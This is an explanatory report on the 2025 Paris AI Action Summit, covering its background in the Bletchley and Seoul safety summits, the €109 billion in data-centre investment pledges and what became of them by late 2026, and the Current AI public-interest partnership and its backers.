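# AI companies at the 2025 Paris AI Action Summit: investments, safety promises and reactions

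## What was the Paris AI Action Summit, and what came before it?

The AI Action Summit was an intergovernmental meeting on artificial intelligence that France and India co-chaired in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. It was the third in a series that began fifteen months earlier with the British government's summit on AI safety. India hosted the fourth in New Delhi in February 2026. Companies took part in these meetings from the start because a handful of them build the systems under discussion. Many more came to Paris, where safety was one of several subjects on the programme. President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of investment in AI in France at the summit.

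### Bletchley Park and Seoul

The first summit, held at Bletchley Park in England on 1 and 2 November 2023, focused narrowly on the misuse of "frontier" AI systems, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, and on people losing control of them, Pouget (2024) writes in *France’s AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI* for the Carnegie Endowment. The hosts capped attendance at 100 people from 30 countries, according to *France’s AI Action Summit* by CSIS, a Washington think tank, and the final declaration had 29 signatories. In it, the governments warned of "catastrophic" harm and of problems in keeping AI systems aligned with human intentions, passages that Tech Policy Press' *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance* cites with some disdain. The summit also led to the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review of the risks chaired by Yoshua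 Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner. He and his colleagues published the first full edition in January 2025, shortly before the Paris meeting.

The Seoul summit followed on 21 and 22 May 2024 and kept largely to the same subject. According to *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, published by the London defence institute RUSI, it produced an interim version of the scientific report and a set of safety frameworks from a wider group of companies. CSIS counts only 11 signatories to the governments' text. Seoul mattered more than Bletchley for the companies because 16 of them, and eventually 20, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which are voluntary promises about how they would handle dangerous models.

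Two terms from Seoul recur throughout the debate about Paris. A *frontier developer* is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude), Google DeepMind, Meta, Elon Musk's xAI and the French company Mistral. A *safety framework* is such a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if a model has them. For example, a company might test whether a model can give an untrained person real help in making a biological weapon, and commit in advance to tightening security, restricting access or withholding the model if it can. The company normally writes the policy and judges the results itself, so a framework's effectiveness depends largely on the company's willingness to follow it.

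### The meeting in Paris

France hosted the next summit and changed "Safety" in its name to "Action", which CSIS interpreted to mean AI adoption. In an interview with the news agency AFP, Anne Bouverot, Macron's special envoy for the summit, promised a tone that was "neither catastrophising, nor naive" (quoted in Rojas, 2025, *U.S. Vice President JD Vance to attend French AI summit*).

The French government argued for widening the subject partly because many countries had been left out. The *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*, from the French president's office, the Élysée, states that only seven countries took part in all the major international AI initiatives, while 119 took part in none. Countries without an AI industry have little say over how anyone tests a frontier model, but they care about access, jobs and language. The organisers set three objectives to match: wider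 access to reliable AI, AI that does less damage to the environment, and effective and inclusive global governance.

They divided the preparatory work into five themes, each under its own envoy:

- Public-interest AI, meaning data, tools and systems that governments and donors fund for general benefit rather than for a company's return. The main plan here was a new international platform to support such projects.
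- The future of work, which covered the effects of AI on jobs and working conditions, and a network of observatories to track them.
- Innovation and culture. This took in faster adoption, infrastructure and copyright, along with much of the work on energy use.
- Trust in AI, which covered safety and security, cyber attacks and the manipulation of information.
- Global governance, where the task was to bring some order to the many overlapping international initiatives.

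The official plan included safety in one of its five themes. The organisers described safety and security as "central to trust" and intended to review the voluntary commitments that the big AI companies had already made. About 30 companies, more than 20 governments and some 50 civil society organisations took part in the discussions on that theme. Across all five themes, more than 700 people joined working groups that met from the summer of 2024. Companies therefore helped prepare the summit, but taking part in such large groups is weak evidence that they influenced the agenda.

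The two days of the summit came at the end of a longer "AI Action Week". The French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025) sets out the order of events: a scientific conference on 6 and 7 February, a weekend on AI and culture, then a large forum at the Grand Palais on 10 February for governments, businesses, researchers, artists and journalists. Macron planned a dinner at the Élysée that evening for his fellow leaders and a few prominent people from AI. The heads of state and government met in plenary session on 11 February, with invited guests from companies and civil society. CSIS puts the attendance at more than 1,000 participants from more than 100 countries, ten times the size of Bletchley. (The Australian Department of Industry's *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement* has a slightly lower figure, "over 90 other countries".)

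Also on 11 February, companies and investors attended an invitation-only Business Day at Station F, a start-up campus in Paris. France Digitale's *Business Day* (2025) lists the organisers as France Digitale, which represents start-ups and their investors, the state investment bank Bpifrance, the economy ministry's directorate for enterprise, the government's French Tech mission and the trade association Numeum. The event's purpose was commercial, and France Digitale invited guests to find their "next AI gem". Roxanne Varza, who runs Station F, was also the summit's envoy for innovation and culture. Her announcement on the Station F website contrasted the event with Bletchley, which took place when "the discourse around AI was very different". There were around 100 side events in all. CSIS describes industry and investors as busy showing products and looking for deals, while everyone else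 seemed to be attending a separate summit.

The organisers had somewhat mixed views of the largest AI companies. In the press kit they called the concentration of AI "in the hands of a few private actors" excessive and presented public-interest AI as part of the solution. A few pages earlier, they listed OpenAI, Google's parent Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft among the companies whose research hubs and decision-making centres France was proud to host. France wanted more competitors to these companies but also wanted their offices and money, and the programme in Paris accommodated both aims.

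### Which company leaders came

The best-documented guests are Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google. Fortune (2025) reports that both were in the audience for Macron's speech at the closing session on 11 February. A photograph in Newsio's *Europe wants to be part of the AI race* (2025) shows Altman talking to Macron at Station F that day.

The evidence for the others is less direct. In his slides *Paris AI Summit summary*, Ali Knott, a computer scientist at Victoria University of Wellington, lists Altman, Pichai, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Arthur Mensch of Mistral, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Brad Smith of Microsoft and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, which runs the main website for sharing open AI models. AFP gives some support for Hassabis and Mensch, as it expected both a week beforehand. Lists from before the event are not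 fully reliable, though. AFP also expected China to send Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang, but Vice-Premier Zhang Guoqing came instead. On 4 February the Élysée was still in talks about inviting Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and had not made clear whether Musk had accepted his invitation.

If Knott's list is right, the heads of at least four frontier developers were in Paris, counting Google DeepMind as one. The chief executive of Anthropic, the summit's best-known critic among the companies, was there.

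### The Paris Statement

The summit's final text is the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet. It runs to six numbered paragraphs and covers only civil uses of AI. The signatories named six priorities:

- making AI accessible, so as to narrow digital divides
- keeping it open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy
- helping innovation to thrive while avoiding market concentration
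- a good effect on jobs and growth
- sustainability
- better coordination of international governance

The text contains few concrete steps and places no obligations on companies. The signatories welcomed the new public-interest platform, an observatory on AI's energy use at the International Energy Agency and the network of observatories on work. They commended the Bletchley and Seoul safety summits, "note[d]" the voluntary commitments from them, and pledged to keep working on transparency and the risks to reliable information. The text does not mention loss of control or catastrophic harm, which were the subject of the Bletchley declaration.

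China signed the summit's declaration, but Reuters reported that day that the United States and the United Kingdom had not. The two countries had different reasons, but their decisions not to sign were awkward because the UK had founded the summit series and the US is home to most of the frontier developers.

The official list of signatories, in the Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025), has 58 countries, plus the European Union and the African Union Commission. The Prime Minister of Canada published the same list. Other totals also circulate. An English release, the Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), lists Estonia twice and omits Cambodia, which leaves 57 different countries. Some writers add the two regional bodies to the 58 countries to reach 60. CSIS and Climate Action's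 *Leaders from government, business and international organisations* give 61, which matches neither list.

After the countries, the English release lists 15 organisations as signatories of the Statement, including the United Nations, the OECD, the consumer federation BEUC and the Partnership on AI, a non-profit. Hugging Face is the only company among them, and no frontier developer signed.

### The companies, and the question about them

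The Paris summit drew frontier AI developers, cloud and data-centre firms, and investors, though the press often grouped them together as "tech companies". Cloud and data-centre firms own the buildings and machines on which AI runs and rent out the computing power. The Élysée named Microsoft, Amazon, Telehouse and the French firms OVHcloud and Scaleway among those that had already invested heavily in France. Investors, such as the Canadian asset manager Brookfield, finance data centres or buy stakes in AI companies. Some companies belong to more than one group. Google trains frontier models and sells cloud computing, and Microsoft sells cloud computing and has put billions of dollars into OpenAI.

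Because of these differences, it would be unfair to expect the same of every company in Paris. The voluntary Seoul commitments cover the testing and handling of frontier models, so they apply to the companies that train them. An asset manager with a data-centre project has no model to test and had made no safety promise to break. The largest sums announced in Paris came from investors, so the €109 billion is poor evidence of what frontier developers wanted from the summit.

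People dispute what each of these companies did and said in Paris, and whether any of them helped shift the focus from the severe risks of advanced AI to adoption, investment and a wider set of social issues. A frontier developer could have pushed for that shift, argued against it, or used its time on stage to talk about its products.

In July 2024, Pouget wrote that the momentum from Bletchley faced "a bump in the road" with France as the next host, and that Paris had an "alternative vision" which it still needed to hone. The French government had thus set its direction at least half a year before any chief executive arrived at the Grand Palais in February 2025. Companies could support or protest that choice in their speeches and pledges at the summit, but these came too late to have caused it. If companies helped bring it about, they did so earlier, in their dealings with the French government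 before the summer of 2024 or in the working groups that followed.

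## What investments were announced around the summit, and what became of them?

When Macron announced the €109 billion on 10 February 2025, he described it as foreign and French private investment that the summit had "confirmed", according to the speech text on the official website Vie publique. Most of the money was for data centres.

The investment pledges were less firm than the word "confirmed" suggests. *Make France an AI Powerhouse* (2025), a press kit from Business France, the state agency that promotes investment in France, contains the official list of 14 pledges. None of the entries describes a signed construction contract. The largest comes from a framework agreement between two governments. Two others rest on memorandums of understanding, which state what the parties hope to do and are not normally binding. Most of the rest are companies' own plans.

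The table gives each pledge and its latest known status as of October 2026. Operators measure the size of a data centre by the electricity it can draw, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW). One gigawatt is roughly the output of a nuclear reactor. GPUs are the chips that do most of the computing for AI.

| Investor | Sum | Purpose | Kind of promise | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates, with French partners | Up to €50bn | AI campus of 1 GW | Framework agreement between governments | Early works at Fouju; first 96 MW due in early 2028 |
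| Brookfield | €20bn | Data centres (up to €15bn) and related infrastructure | Announced plan | Raised to as much as €30bn in June 2026; sites at Cambrai and Escaudain |
| Fluidstack | €10bn at first | AI supercomputer of up to 1 GW, due in 2026 | Memorandum with the French state | Abandoned; SoftBank has taken over the site |
| Amazon | €6bn by 2031 | Cloud infrastructure | Company plan, public since May 2024 | No update known |
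| Digital Realty | Over €5bn, and potentially €1bn more | Data centres around Paris and Marseille | Programme under way since 2020; the last €1bn an intention | Main Paris campus due for completion in 2025 |
| Apollo | Up to €5bn | Energy projects | Offer of finance | No update known |
| Evroc | Up to €4bn | Data centre of 96 MW at Mougins | Announced plan | Due in 2025; no opening known |
| Prologis | Over €3.5bn | 400 MW of data centres near Paris | Announced plan | Due in 2030 |
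| Iliad | Over €3bn | Data centres, GPUs and AI research | Company plan | No update known |
| Equinix | Over €630m | Data centres | Company plan, on top of €750m from 2022 | A €350m centre opened as the summit began |
| Telehouse | €400m | Space for up to 25,000 GPUs | Memorandum with an engineering firm | Due by 2026; no opening known |
| Sesterce | €400m at first | Data centre in the Drôme | Announced plan | Now SoftBank's partner at Le Bosquel; no update on the Drôme known |
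| Mistral | None given | AI cluster in Essonne | Company plan | Loan for GPUs completed in March 2026; no opening known |
| Eclairion | None given | Second data-centre site, at Bessé-sur-Braye | Announced plan | No update known |

### How the €109 billion adds up

Business France does not explain how it arrived at "more than €109 billion". The sums in its kit add up to €108.9 billion only if the Emirati pledge is counted as €50 billion and Amazon's as €6 billion. Adding Equinix's older €750 million brings the total to €109.7 billion. The headline figure almost certainly uses the highest number for the Emirati pledge, the largest of them. These totals, and the other totals and shares below, were calculated for this report.

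The €50 billion Emirati figure was the top of a range. On the day of the announcement, SiliconANGLE's *France announces €109B investment to boost AI ecosystem* (2025) put the contribution at €30 to €50 billion. Stargardter's Reuters article, *FACTBOX-Details of 110 billion euros in investment pledges at France's AI summit* (2025), reported that it "could hit" €50 billion in the years ahead, and the press kit also used the words "up to". Four days after the announcement, Business France's *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit* (2025) omitted the qualification and stated that the Emirates would build a €50 billion campus. If they spend €30 billion, the French total falls to €88.9 billion.

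The Emirates and Brookfield together account for 64% of the total, or 56% if the Emirati figure is €30 billion. With Fluidstack, the three largest pledges make up 73% of the full €109 billion. The outcome therefore depends mostly on these three investors, and the other eleven could all keep their pledges without making much difference.

Some of the investment predated the summit. Amazon had announced its plan in May 2024 at Choose France, the annual investment summit that Macron hosts. Digital Realty's €5 billion covers 13 data centres in a programme that began in 2020, so builders had finished some of the work before the summit. Together, the two plans make up €11 billion, a tenth of the total. Excluding them and counting the Emirates' investment at €30 billion leaves about €78 billion.

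Business France doesn't seem to have followed a consistent rule in deciding what to count. Microsoft announced €4 billion for France in the same month as Amazon, yet the kit mentions it separately as an earlier achievement, and the other investments add up to the total without it. SiliconANGLE also lists €10 billion from the state bank Bpifrance, which is missing from the official list. That money may overlap with the funding for the Emirati campus, since Bpifrance later became a shareholder in it. Counted in full, it would raise the total to about €119 billion.

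Double counting continued after the summit. Choose France's *8e édition du Sommet* (2025), the press kit for the May 2025 investment summit, names Amazon, Brookfield and Digital Realty again among 53 announcements worth €40.8 billion. This total probably overlaps with the one from the AI summit, so adding them together would be misleading.

Reuters and Business France's press kit also differ on smaller points. Reuters counts Equinix's €630 million as part of the €750 million, while Business France presents it as additional. Reuters also reports that Apollo, an American investment firm, is putting up a first tranche of $5 billion for energy projects. Business France says only that Apollo "is prepared to finance" up to €5 billion, which is a weaker promise.

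A more serious problem is that the investors don't seem to have counted the same things. The Emirati campus works out at €50 billion per gigawatt and the data centre of the Swedish cloud company Evroc at about €42 billion, while Prologis, a logistics property company, planned to spend about €9 billion per gigawatt. The price of land or concrete is unlikely to explain differences this large. I expect the expensive projects include the GPUs and the cheaper ones cover only the building and its power supply, leaving the tenants to buy the chips, though the investors didn't specify this in their announcements. If so, a ranking of the investors by the size of their pledges partly reflects what each of them chose to count.

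### Who was paying

The Emirates and two investment firms, Brookfield and Apollo, account for €75 billion, or 69%, of the stated sums (again calculated by addition, with the Emirates at €50 billion). Cloud and telecoms companies (Amazon, Fluidstack, Evroc, Sesterce and the French telecoms group Iliad) account for €23.4 billion. Companies whose main business is data centres or property account for the remaining €10.5 billion.

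None of the stated sums came from a frontier developer. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are not among the 14 investors. Mistral is one of the 14, but no figure is given for its project, which SiliconANGLE described as a multibillion-dollar data centre. The other pledges already add up to €109 billion, so that total does not seem to include Mistral's project.

Mistral needed the computing power that others were offering to pay for. It later became a shareholder in the Emirati-backed campus and its first customer. The American developers had no comparable role in the French plan.

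Governments were also involved in the investment, which Macron had described as private. The Emirati money followed an agreement between two presidents, and a French state bank joined the resulting project. The French state also offered help with running costs. Business France advertised a tax rebate of €10.50 per megawatt-hour for large data centres and a discount of €5.70 per megawatt-hour on network fees, both subject to conditions. A one-gigawatt site that qualified for both and ran at full power all year would save about €140 million (8.76 million MWh × €16.20).

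### The Emirati campus at Fouju

The campus now has a grid connection agreement, a first customer and a site in Fouju, a village of 650 people south-east of Paris. Its developer is Campus AI, a joint venture between the Abu Dhabi investment company MGX, Bpifrance, Mistral and the American chipmaker Nvidia.

On 26 January 2026 the consortium and RTE, which runs the French transmission grid, formalised the connection under a new accelerated procedure, according to Choose France's *9e édition du Sommet* (2026). The initial capacity is 700 MW. ChannelNews' *Campus AI double son objectif de capacité en France à 3 GW* reports that the construction company Eiffage has a contract worth more than €120 million for the high-voltage substation, roads and other shared works. Mistral has reserved 96 MW, which should be running in early 2028, and may increase this to 200 MW.

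Choose France described Fouju as under construction in June 2026, which probably meant preparatory work. *France's data centre ambitions bump up against rural fears*, an AFP report carried by Terra Daily the same week, still called it a planned facility and described residents attending information meetings. The regional environment authority had called the project's scale "extraordinary", which worried some residents. One complained that the planners presented everything as beautiful and fantastic.

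The partners are planning a second site. *MGX, strategic partners to expand Campus AI in France with second site* (2026), from the Emirati state news agency WAM, gives a new national goal of up to 3 GW and says the second site "doubles the initial investment". Choose France puts the investment in the second site at about €7.5 billion. If both statements refer to the same money, the consortium had committed only about €7.5 billion to Fouju, 15% of the €50 billion Macron had counted. The rest would have to come from later phases or from customers.

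This is still a good deal for Mistral. Alliancy's *Campus AI prépare jusqu'à 3 GW de capacité de calcul* reports that the company will have priority access to the additional computing capacity and wants to secure 1 GW in total by 2030. It has reserved 96 MW so far, about a tenth of that.

### Brookfield and Data4

At Choose France on 1 June 2026, the Canadian firm Brookfield raised its pledge to invest in France from €20 billion to as much as €30 billion. The plan splits the money between a large AI site at E-Valley, near Cambrai, and a former steelworks at Escaudain, both in the north.

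Data4, a French data-centre company that Brookfield bought in 2023, is leading the Escaudain project. LineaEDP's *Data4 Escaudain* reports that the company plans to invest €5 billion in four data centres with a combined capacity of 700 MW, after twelve months of further studies and preliminary works. The local authority chose Data4 as its exclusive partner in late 2025. Mediacités' *Data centers* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the head of that authority said the two sides were signing a preliminary sale agreement and that Data4 would then apply for its permits. Escaudain is one of the five sites with accelerated grid access, and its initial capacity under that procedure covers the whole 700 MW.

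The figures leave some questions open. If Escaudain costs €5 billion, €25 billion remains for Cambrai, unless Brookfield includes equipment that Data4 leaves out. Data4 plans to invest just over €20 billion across Europe by 2030. Under the original pledge, it was to lead as much as €15 billion of investment in France. Reaching that maximum would take about three-quarters of its European spending, which is possible for a company based in Paris but a large share.

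I still consider this the most solid of the three largest pledges. Brookfield owns Data4, an established operator with data centres in six countries, which has land and a grid connection in prospect at Escaudain. Data4's president, Olivier Micheli, told a regional forum that the sector makes many announcements and that Data4 always carries out its own.

### Fluidstack and Le Bosquel

The British cloud company Fluidstack planned to build one of the world's largest AI supercomputers at Le Bosquel, near Amiens, but the project failed. Fluidstack had signed a memorandum with the French government that planned €10 billion for the first phase and a start of operation in 2026. In March 2026 FrenchWeb's *FLUIDSTACK* relayed a Bloomberg report that the company had abandoned the site, along with a French project linked to Mistral. Nobody had officially confirmed the withdrawal at the time, but by June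 Mediacités treated it as a fact.

Fluidstack's timetable had looked doubtful from the start. The press kit that announced a 2026 launch also described, for investors, a fast-track procedure that the government and RTE were considering to connect sites of up to 1 GW by 2028 or 2029. Le Bosquel later became one of the fast-track sites, so Fluidstack had promised to open about two years before even the accelerated procedure would have supplied the power. FrenchWeb points out that the company had also never explained publicly how it would divide the €10 billion between debt, its own capital and partners. It attributes the withdrawal mainly to the American market, where Fluidstack was signing contracts with AI companies and had easier access to finance and chips.

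After the summit, the Japanese technology investor SoftBank announced plans to invest up to €75 billion in 5 GW of data centres in France, starting with €45 billion for 3.1 GW at Le Bosquel, Dunkirk and Bouchain by 2031. The Decoder's *SoftBank plans 75 billion euro AI data center buildout in France* reports that SoftBank will work at Le Bosquel with Sesterce, the French company that had pledged €400 million at the summit.

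On paper, France has therefore replaced a €10 billion investment with a much larger one, but the new project was at an early stage. Mediacités reports that the parties put the deal together in barely two months and had not yet begun feasibility studies. The financing is also uncertain. The Decoder notes that many of SoftBank's infrastructure projects elsewhere have yet to materialise, and that lenders reduced one of the loans it was taking out against its stake in OpenAI.

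### Mistral's own data centre

Mistral promised to open Europe's largest AI cluity in Essonne, south of Paris, by the summer of 2025. *Mistral réunit 722 millions d'euros pour financer l'achat de 13 800 GPU* (Laurent, 2026) reports that the company completed an $830 million loan in March 2026 to buy 13,800 Nvidia GPUs for its data centre. If that is the Essonne site, as seems likely, Mistral missed its date by a wide margin. It does not appear to have announced an opening since.

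The loan does provide evidence that the project is funded, which is missing for most of the smaller pledges. La Clé Publique's *Mistral lève 3 milliards pour sa capacité de calcul européenne* (2026), from a small independent outlet, says Mistral also raised €3 billion in September 2026 at a valuation above €21 billion. Two months earlier, Microsoft, one of the world's largest cloud providers, had agreed to use part of Mistral's European computing infrastructure in a deal worth several billion dollars, so Mistral is starting to rent out computing power as well as train models.

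### How much exists by late 2026

None of the largest new projects is known to be running. The clearest example of a finished building is Equinix's €350 million PA13x data centre at Meudon, outside Paris, which was not a result of the summit. Equinix inaugurated it as the summit opened, with the French industry minister present.

The government's count is more favourable. Choose France says that 11 of the 13 companies that announced data-centre plans at the AI summit and at Choose France in 2025 had secured at least one site by June 2026. This is progress, because a project needs land before it can apply for permits, but securing a site comes well before having permits, finance and electricity. The count also combines two events, and the AI summit's list alone has 14 names, so the count doesn't show how many of the summit's investors are on course.

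Choose France gives conflicting figures for the power that developers had secured for data centres by the end of 2025, with 6 GW on one page and 15 GW on another. Business France had reported in February 2025 that 5 GW was already going through the connection process. If 6 GW is correct and the two measures are comparable, the total grew by only about 1 GW between February and the end of the year.

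Power and permits are the main constraints, and the government has worked on both. It has identified 63 suitable sites, up from 35 at the time of the summit. The fast-track procedure cuts the wait for a grid connection to three or four years at a few large sites. In April 2026 parliament passed a law that allows large data centres to become "projects of major national interest", which lets the state override some local planning steps. Business France had told investors in February 2025 to expect this soon. Chang (2026) reports in *France attracted over EUR110 billion in AI and data center pledges* that officials and investors were still warning in June 2026 that the grid and administrative approvals could cause delays.

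That headline refers to new pledges made at Choose France in 2026. The official total for that event was €93 billion, but the pledges from SoftBank, Brookfield, Campus AI and the Dutch cloud company Nebius would exceed €100 billion if SoftBank's full €75 billion counted. The government must have counted less than that for SoftBank, probably its initial €45 billion. If it had been as cautious about the Emirates' pledge in 2025, the €109 billion total would have been considerably smaller.

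### The European announcements and Stargate

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, used the summit to launch InvestAI, which aims to "mobilise" €200 billion. The EU AI Champions Initiative, a group of investors and companies led by the American venture capital firm General Catalyst, had just announced €150 billion, along with demands on regulation. In her speech, von der Leyen presented InvestAI as adding €50 billion to that €150 billion, so the two initiatives total €200 billion, not €350 billion.

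The most concrete part of the €200 billion InvestAI initiative is a €20 billion fund for four AI gigafactories, which are very large computing centres for training AI models. Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *Commission launches new InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025) explains that the fund's initial money would come from existing EU programmes, including Horizon Europe and InvestEU, and that member states could contribute. Some of the money had therefore already been set aside by the EU for digital projects. Each gigafactory would have around 100,000 advanced chips, about seven times as many as Mistral financed with its loan.

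The details of the private €150 billion are less clear. SiliconANGLE lists General Catalyst, KKR, Blackstone and EQT among the backers and reports that more than 60 companies were taking part. It isn't clear whether any of the French pledges also count towards the European total, so adding the €109 billion to the €200 billion could count some money twice. Current AI's $400 million was separate and had a different purpose.

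Macron compared the French total with Stargate, a plan OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank had announced in January 2025 to spend as much as $500 billion on American data centres, and claimed that it was "the same ratio". By population, he was about right. The €109 billion was worth $112 billion, or roughly $1,650 for each person in France, against $1,470 for each American (assuming populations of 68 and 340 million). Counting the Emirates' pledge at €30 billion lowers the French figure to around $1,340. Relative to the size of each economy, the French pledges were larger than Stargate.

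The two plans were less comparable in nature. Both were intentions rather than secured funding, but Stargate was built around a frontier developer that knew how it would use the computers. The French total combined 14 separate announcements, some with no known customer, so Macron needed investors to believe that customers would come.

### Was it a good use of the money?

The French government had two main arguments for the spending. The first was that it would reduce dependence on other countries. Capacity Media's *Brookfield pledges €20bn to energise France's AI infrastructure ambitions* reports that Macron called Brookfield's investment part of "a battle for independence". The second, which Macron (2026) made beside SoftBank's chief executive, was that the new data centres would help Europe catch up in computing capacity. Batiactu's *Vers un changement d'échelle pour les data centers ?*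 (2026) notes that France already has more than 350 data centres by one official estimate, but that the government still considers this too few for digital sovereignty.

Business France also argued that building data centres in France rather than elsewhere would reduce the industry's carbon footprint. Most French electricity is nuclear, so it produced only about 21 grams of CO2 per kilowatt-hour in 2024, compared with an EU average of 292 grams in 2023. France also exported 89 terawatt-hours more electricity than it imported.

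AlgorithmWatch is a European organisation that campaigns on the social effects of automated systems. In *AI Action Summit in Paris*, its directors Müller and Spielkamp objected to putting "more money and resources into building larger and larger AI models" that use huge amounts of energy and water and mainly benefit a few companies' executives and investors. They were particularly unimpressed by Macron's slogan "plug, baby, plug", which they thought treated nuclear power as a reason to stop worrying about energy consumption. They wanted smaller, targeted systems that serve the public, and welcomed Current AI as a step towards this.

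I think the government's environmental argument is strong for the first few gigawatts and gets weaker as the pledges grow. Chang puts the capacity promised at Choose France in 2026 at about 10 GW. By my calculation, that capacity would use 88 terawatt-hours a year if it ran continuously at full power, almost exactly the surplus France exported in 2024. Real data centres use less than their maximum, and Business France expects production to grow by 2% a year. Still, France would be using electricity it currently sells to neighbours with dirtier grids, and they would have to replace it.

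The case for independence is also mixed. Computers on French soil are subject to French law, and Mistral will have capacity it could hardly have financed alone. But most of the capital is foreign, and Mistral buys its chips from Nvidia. MGX and SoftBank, which back two of the largest French projects, also back Stargate.

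## What were Current AI and the other initiatives that companies backed in Paris?

Companies backed several smaller initiatives in Paris with a public purpose. The largest was Current AI, the international platform that the organisers had planned under their public-interest theme. Its backers announced $400 million, less than half a percent of the €109 billion for infrastructure. Eleven technology leaders signed an open letter supporting it. Companies also joined ROOST, which makes software for protecting people online, and a coalition on the environmental impact of AI.

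### How Current AI began

Martin Tisné founded Current AI as an association in February 2025 and chairs its board, according to his biography at the Groupe d'études géopolitiques, a French think tank. Kahn (2025), in *France, tech companies and philanthropies back $400 million foundation*, describes him as France's special envoy for public-interest AI at the summit and the chief executive of the AI Collaborative, part of the philanthropy of eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar. The AI Collaborative was also one of Current AI's main funders. Since Current AI came out of the theme Tisné prepared for the French government, it looks much more like a project of the French state and a few foundations that companies joined than one that companies came up with.

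Current AI's founders wanted to raise far more than the initial $400 million. The MacArthur Foundation, an American charity and one of the first funders, gives the target as a total of $2.5 billion over five years, which would have left about $2.1 billion to raise. *Google-backed public interest AI partnership launches with $400M+ for open ecosystem building* describes the target as $2.5 billion "more", but the foundation is the better source because it is a funder.

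The partners announced three lines of work:

- Data: wider access to valuable, locally relevant datasets in areas such as healthcare, education and the media.
- Openness: open standards, and open-source tools and infrastructure that anyone can inspect and adapt.
- Accountability: auditing, transparency and public engagement, including ways to measure the social and environmental effects of AI.

The initiatives shared the aim of funding "public goods", which economists define as things that many people can use at once without using them up, and that it is hard to stop anyone from using. A published dataset comes close. Companies tend to spend too little on public goods because their competitors also benefit, which is the usual argument for governments and charities to pay.

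Tisné expected many of the projects to be datasets. He told Kahn that a lack of data, not computing power, was holding back public-interest AI. Much of the data that cancer researchers need, for example, is not on the internet, and governments often hold useful records that outsiders can't easily access. The difficulty is opening these records without revealing private information about the people in them. He also wanted to support small models built for particular tasks, which use less energy and are easier to check for bias.

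Current AI makes grants but doesn't seem to hold regular competitions. Granted AI, a grant-search service, found no open calls, eligibility rules or standard award sizes on Current AI's website, and advised applicants to contact the organisation directly. This account is second-hand, and the practice may change. If it is right, Current AI now awards grants partly through personal contact, which favours applicants who already know the right people, although the organisation aims to widen access to AI.

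### Who promised what

Nine countries backed Current AI, including France and Slovenia, according to the official list in the MacArthur Foundation's *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025). Computer Weekly's *Two major AI initiatives launched* (2025) also gives nine but names ten, including India, and Euronews (2025) lists eleven, including Slovakia. Neither India nor Slovakia is on the official list.

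The same release groups the other backers into core partners, supporters and individual "champions". The table lists these groups and what is known about each one's contribution.

| Kind of backer | Who | Known contribution |
|---|---|---|
| French government | France | €100 million |
| Other governments | Chile, Finland, Germany, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria, Slovenia, Switzerland | A commitment to support the partnership; no individual sums in the release |
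| Philanthropies (core partners) | AI Collaborative, Ford, MacArthur, Patrick J. McGovern | Part of the $400 million; no individual sums in the release |
| Companies (core partners) | Google, Salesforce | Part of the $400 million; no individual sums in the release |
| Supporters | Hugging Face, Instacart, Pleias, Sakana AI, Norrsken Foundation | Unspecified support |
| Champions | Eleven technology leaders | Signatures on an open letter |

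The French figure comes from The Next Web's *A $400M nonprofit backed by France and DeepMind*, published in July 2026. France's contribution was worth about $103 million at the February 2025 exchange rate, a quarter of the total. The remaining $297 million or so was therefore split among four philanthropies, two companies and possibly eight governments. The launch release contains no breakdown, so Google could have given $100 million or $5 million. The partners also did not specify whether the companies were contributing cash or in-kind support such as computing time or staff, which costs a cloud company less to provide than the list price suggests.

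Google and Salesforce, an American business-software company, were named as funders, but it is less clear what the supporters contributed. Kahn inferred from the two labels that supporters had committed less money than core partners, and some may have committed none. The Next Web lists Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, as a backer where the release lists Google, but this is presumably the same contribution.

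Accounts differ on how to describe the $400 million. The release called it an "investment", Kahn's article called it an "endowment", and Lomas called it "pledges". The French Foreign Ministry gives the amount as €400 million, which would be slightly more. "Pledges" is probably the most accurate word, since Current AI was only just being set up and none of these accounts shows that the money had arrived. "Investment" is misleading in that the backers do not expect a return. Current AI's chief executive later said, "They're not investors, they're funders."

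### The technology leaders' letter

The open letter came out on Sunday 9 February, the day before the summit. *LinkedIn cofounder Reid Hoffman, Hugging Face CEO Clement Delangue sign open letter* (Kahn, 2025) listed ten initial signatories. Free Malaysia Today's *11 tech bosses back launch of ‘public interest’ AI partnership* listed eleven the same day, as did the official release two days later, so one name was probably added late.

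The best-known signatories were LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, Arthur Mensch of Mistral and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face. Four others ran or helped to run organisations that build AI models: Jonas Andrulis of Aleph Alpha in Germany, Patrick Pérez of the Paris laboratory Kyutai, Anastasia Stasenko of the French start-up Pleias and Ren Ito of Sakana AI in Japan. The rest were Fidji Simo of the grocery-delivery company Instacart, Eléonore Crespo of the software company Pigment, and the investors and founders Brent Hoberman and Niklas Adalberth.

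They wrote that "to achieve the best out of AI, society must be in charge", and called on governments, technology companies and civil society to create "new global public goods in AI". By this they meant public datasets that protect privacy, incentives to develop smaller and greener open models, and more research into how people use AI in schools, hospitals and home care.

The signatories asked much of others in the letter, but Kahn's detailed account of it includes no commitments of their own, such as a promise to release a dataset, open a model or pay into Current AI. According to Free Malaysia Today, the eleven leaders said they would support the organisation's mission, which each of them could interpret as they liked.

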